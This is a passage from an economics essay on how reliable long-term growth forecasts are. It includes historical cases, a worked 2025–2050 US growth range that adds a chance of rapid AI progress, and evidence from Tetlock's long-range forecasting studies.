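The last candidate is pessimism, which Fogel thought ran through all the postwar forecasts. Seven of the fourteen forecasts were too gloomy and seven too hopeful, counting Keynes's short working week as hopeful. Hansen, Summers, Gordon and *Limits* each offered a theory of why growth or investment must run into a limit, and all four have been too pessimistic so far. Forecasts made without such a theory erred in both directions. But Gordon's numbers were close for six other rich countries, so theories of limits don't always fail.

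### Reasons for wider ranges

One of economists' worst forecasts predates all of these cases. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that whenever ordinary people became better off, they would have more surviving children, and population growth would push incomes back down to subsistence. About twenty years later, David Ricardo expected a growing population to farm poorer and poorer land, raising rents and shrinking profits until nobody had a reason to invest.

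Both theories explained the past quite well, since living standards had barely risen for many centuries. But as Friedman points out, neither man grasped what continuing technical change would do, and before them Adam Smith had credited rising productivity to specialisation alone. It became clear only in the 1830s that the improvement in Britain and America was more than a temporary upswing. A forecast range based on the previous thousand years would not have included the growth that followed.

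Economists kept doubting that growth would last, even after it had begun. Fogel recalls that Simon Kuznets, who won a Nobel prize for his work on measuring growth, used to tell his students not to rely on economists for accurate forecasts. Kuznets said that economists in 1850 thought the progress of the previous decade was too great to continue, and that those at the end of the century thought the same about the previous fifty years. He recommended science fiction instead, though he thought even Jules Verne had been too cautious. This is a conference anecdote that names none of the economists, so it doesn't show how common the error was.

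The postwar boom is better evidence. While American economists were debating stagnation, income per person in western Europe began two decades of growth at about 3.8 percent a year, twice the long-run average of 1.9 percent that Fogel gives for the leading economies. Much of this growth was recovery and catching up with the United States, whose own growth rose far less. Still, rich countries departed from their growth trend for about as long as the time between now and 2050, and few economists had expected it.

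### Reasons to stay near the trend

Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers have all arrived since 1870, and none of them moved American growth far from 2 percent for long.

Forecasts of a lasting acceleration at the frontier have done badly. One of the earliest came from the American historian Henry Adams, whose story *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) retells. Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, turned this into a general law of acceleration, and predicted in 1909 that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". American GDP per person grew 1.6 percent in 2025. The magazine writers of 1997 and the professional forecasters of 2004 made milder versions of the same mistake.

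This record is smaller than it looks, because few people have forecast an acceleration with a specific date and number. The leading economists of the day did not forecast the one lasting acceleration, which came after 1800. The failures are therefore better evidence about the people who forecast accelerations than about how often accelerations occur.

### Does AI belong with electricity or with the Industrial Revolution?

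Much of the dispute is about which past events are similar to AI. If AI resembles the general-purpose technologies since 1870, the best guess is growth near 2 percent a year, with perhaps a decade or two of faster growth. If it resembles farming and the Industrial Revolution, there are only two precedents, and growth became many times faster after both.

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is less about AI than about how technology has changed in the past. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he thinks each new technology improves faster than the one before, so progress as a whole keeps speeding up. Sceptics see the same history as a series of separate technologies that levelled off. Fisher and Severini conclude that those who call a transformation inevitable face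 a formidable burden of proof. That burden is much lighter for an economist who gives a transformation a 14 percent chance.

A strong historical argument for the ordinary class is that the economy has already automated most of the work people used to do. By Friedman's figures, about three-fifths of American workers in 1870 were farmers, farmhands, labourers or domestic servants. Those jobs now employ about 3 percent. Machines took over much of that work, and growth stayed close to 2 percent throughout.

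But those workers, or their children, moved into jobs that machines could not do. If AI and robots could do the new jobs too, workers would have no comparable jobs to move into, and nothing in this record would rule out explosive growth. So the choice of class depends on whether some tasks will remain that only people can do, and on how much of the economy those tasks make up.

The ordinary class seems the better guide for the next ten years or so, because AI has advanced fastest in software and mathematics, while most physical work still needs people and firms are slow to reorganise. The case for using it is much weaker for the 2040s. But even the industrial class does not guarantee fast growth by 2050, since the first Industrial Revolution had been under way for about half a century before people could be sure it would last.

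### A range for growth to 2050

A numerical example, forecasting the average yearly growth of American GDP per person from 2025 to 2050, shows how much these arguments matter. The central forecast is the average since 1870, which is about 1.9 percent including the slow years after 2007.

The same method would have made the following errors in the past:

| Forecast made in | Period | Average to date (%) | Actual growth (%) | Error (points) |
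|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1929–2007 | 1.76 | 2.23 | −0.47 |
| 1946 | 1946–1992 | 1.86 | 2.1 | −0.24 |
| 1973 | 1973–1995 | 2.06 | 1.82 | +0.24 |
| 2007 | 2007–2025 | 2.03 | 1.3 | +0.73 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error:

√((0.47² + 0.24² + 0.24² + 0.73²) / 4) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

Four overlapping errors from one unusually steady country probably make the future look too predictable. If the underlying growth rate drifts by about 0.2 points a year, the typical error over 25 years is nearer 0.9 points. The example uses 0.7, halfway between the two. In a bell curve, 80 percent of outcomes fall within 1.28 typical errors of the centre, so the range is:

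1.9 ± 1.28 × 0.7 = 1.0 to 2.8 percent a year

By 2050, income per person would be 28 percent higher at the bottom of the range and twice as high at the top. The matching 68 percent range, 1.2 to 2.6 percent, is almost the same as Müller and Watson's. Lunsford and West (2023) tested ranges like theirs and found them about right on average, though not for each country.

Now add AI. The economists in the 2026 survey gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Their forecast for the late 2040s in that scenario, less 0.3 points for population growth, is 3.2 percent per person, with an 80 percent range of 0.7 to 6.7. The example assumes that these rates hold for the whole 25 years, that the probabilities on each side of 3.2 percent follow half a bell curve, and that growth in the other 86 percent of cases follows the historical range. Then, for any growth rate g:

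chance of growth above g = 0.86 × (chance in the historical range) + 0.14 × (chance in the rapid scenario)

| Average growth of US income per person, 2025–2050 (percent a year) | History alone | With a 14% chance of rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80 percent range | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Top of the 80 percent range | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Exceeded one time in 20 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
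| Exceeded one time in 100 | 3.5 | 7.2 |

The middle of the forecast hardly moves, and the top of the 80 percent range rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but the chance of growth above 4 percent a year rises from about 0.1 percent to 5.5 percent. With growth of 7.2 percent a year, income would be almost six times as high by 2050. Ruling out the slow scenario would raise the chance of the rapid one to 23 percent, which would lift the top of the range to 3.7 percent.

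Changing the growth assumed in the rapid scenario matters far more than changing the scenario's odds. If that growth averaged 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's model once AI can do every task, the top of the 80 percent range would jump from 3.2 to 18 percent. This is because the scenario has a 14 percent chance and the range leaves out only the highest 10 percent of outcomes. If the scenario had a 9 percent chance instead, the top would be 3.5 percent. No one can confidently tell a 9 percent chance from a 14 percent one, so a single range is a poor summary here. It is better to give the historical range and the chance of a break separately.

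Even forecasts based on "history alone" depend on assumptions, including the choice of statistical method. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* uses a method that lets growth drift a lot, and reports a 67 percent range of −1.1 to 4.8 percent for annual growth in American income per person over 25 years. That implies about one chance in six that income per person will fall by a quarter or more. It has not fallen that much over any 25-year period since 1870, so the range seems much too wide.

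### How well people judge decades ahead

The 14 percent is the least secure number in the example because it is a judgement, and researchers have rarely tested judgement over such long periods. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for a usable track record on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found that very little could be learned from past exercises.

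Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and their forecasts usually had no simple baseline for comparison. Often nobody had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Growth forecasts avoid some of these problems because statistical agencies publish the outcomes and past growth provides a baseline, but most of them also lacked probabilities.

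The best direct evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chances that countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would change. Some forecasters were specialists and the rest were well-informed generalists.

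The team's follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), scores how well each group distinguished events that happened from events that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no clear advantage.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many reasons. Forecasting growth with ordinary AI may be a bit like forecasting which countries will build a bomb, since economists know roughly how adoption and cost savings add up, but they have no past cases to learn from for AI that replaces most labour. In Tetlock's earlier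 research, specialists also struggled to beat simple extrapolation on economic indicators, even a few years ahead.

The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, 65 percent of their answers were zero, and the researchers say they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Still, averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. That is a reason to trust the AI survey's averages over any one economist's forecast, except where the economists all make the same mistake, as the Japanese economists did.

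The other finding is that most people raised their estimates too little as the horizon lengthened. A 1 percent yearly risk adds up to 63 percent over a century. Similarly, the economists' 14 percent covers only the years to 2030. If the chance were the same in each of the five 5-year periods up to 2050, it would add up to:

1 − 0.86⁵ = 53 percent

The worked example therefore understates the chance that rapid AI progress arrives before 2050, although an arrival in the 2040s would leave few years to raise the average.

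Nobody can yet check how good such probabilities are for AI, because the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They also describe a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. Discussion may not help much either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters argue for four months about dangers such as AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

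A good record can also mislead when the event is rare. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave an 11 percent chance of a nuclear war within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18 percent. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. Economists who have always forecast 2 percent growth are in a similar position. For rare events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. If rapid AI progress doesn't come, someone who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.01 and someone who gave it 14 percent scores 0.15. If it does come, they score 4.6 and 2.0.
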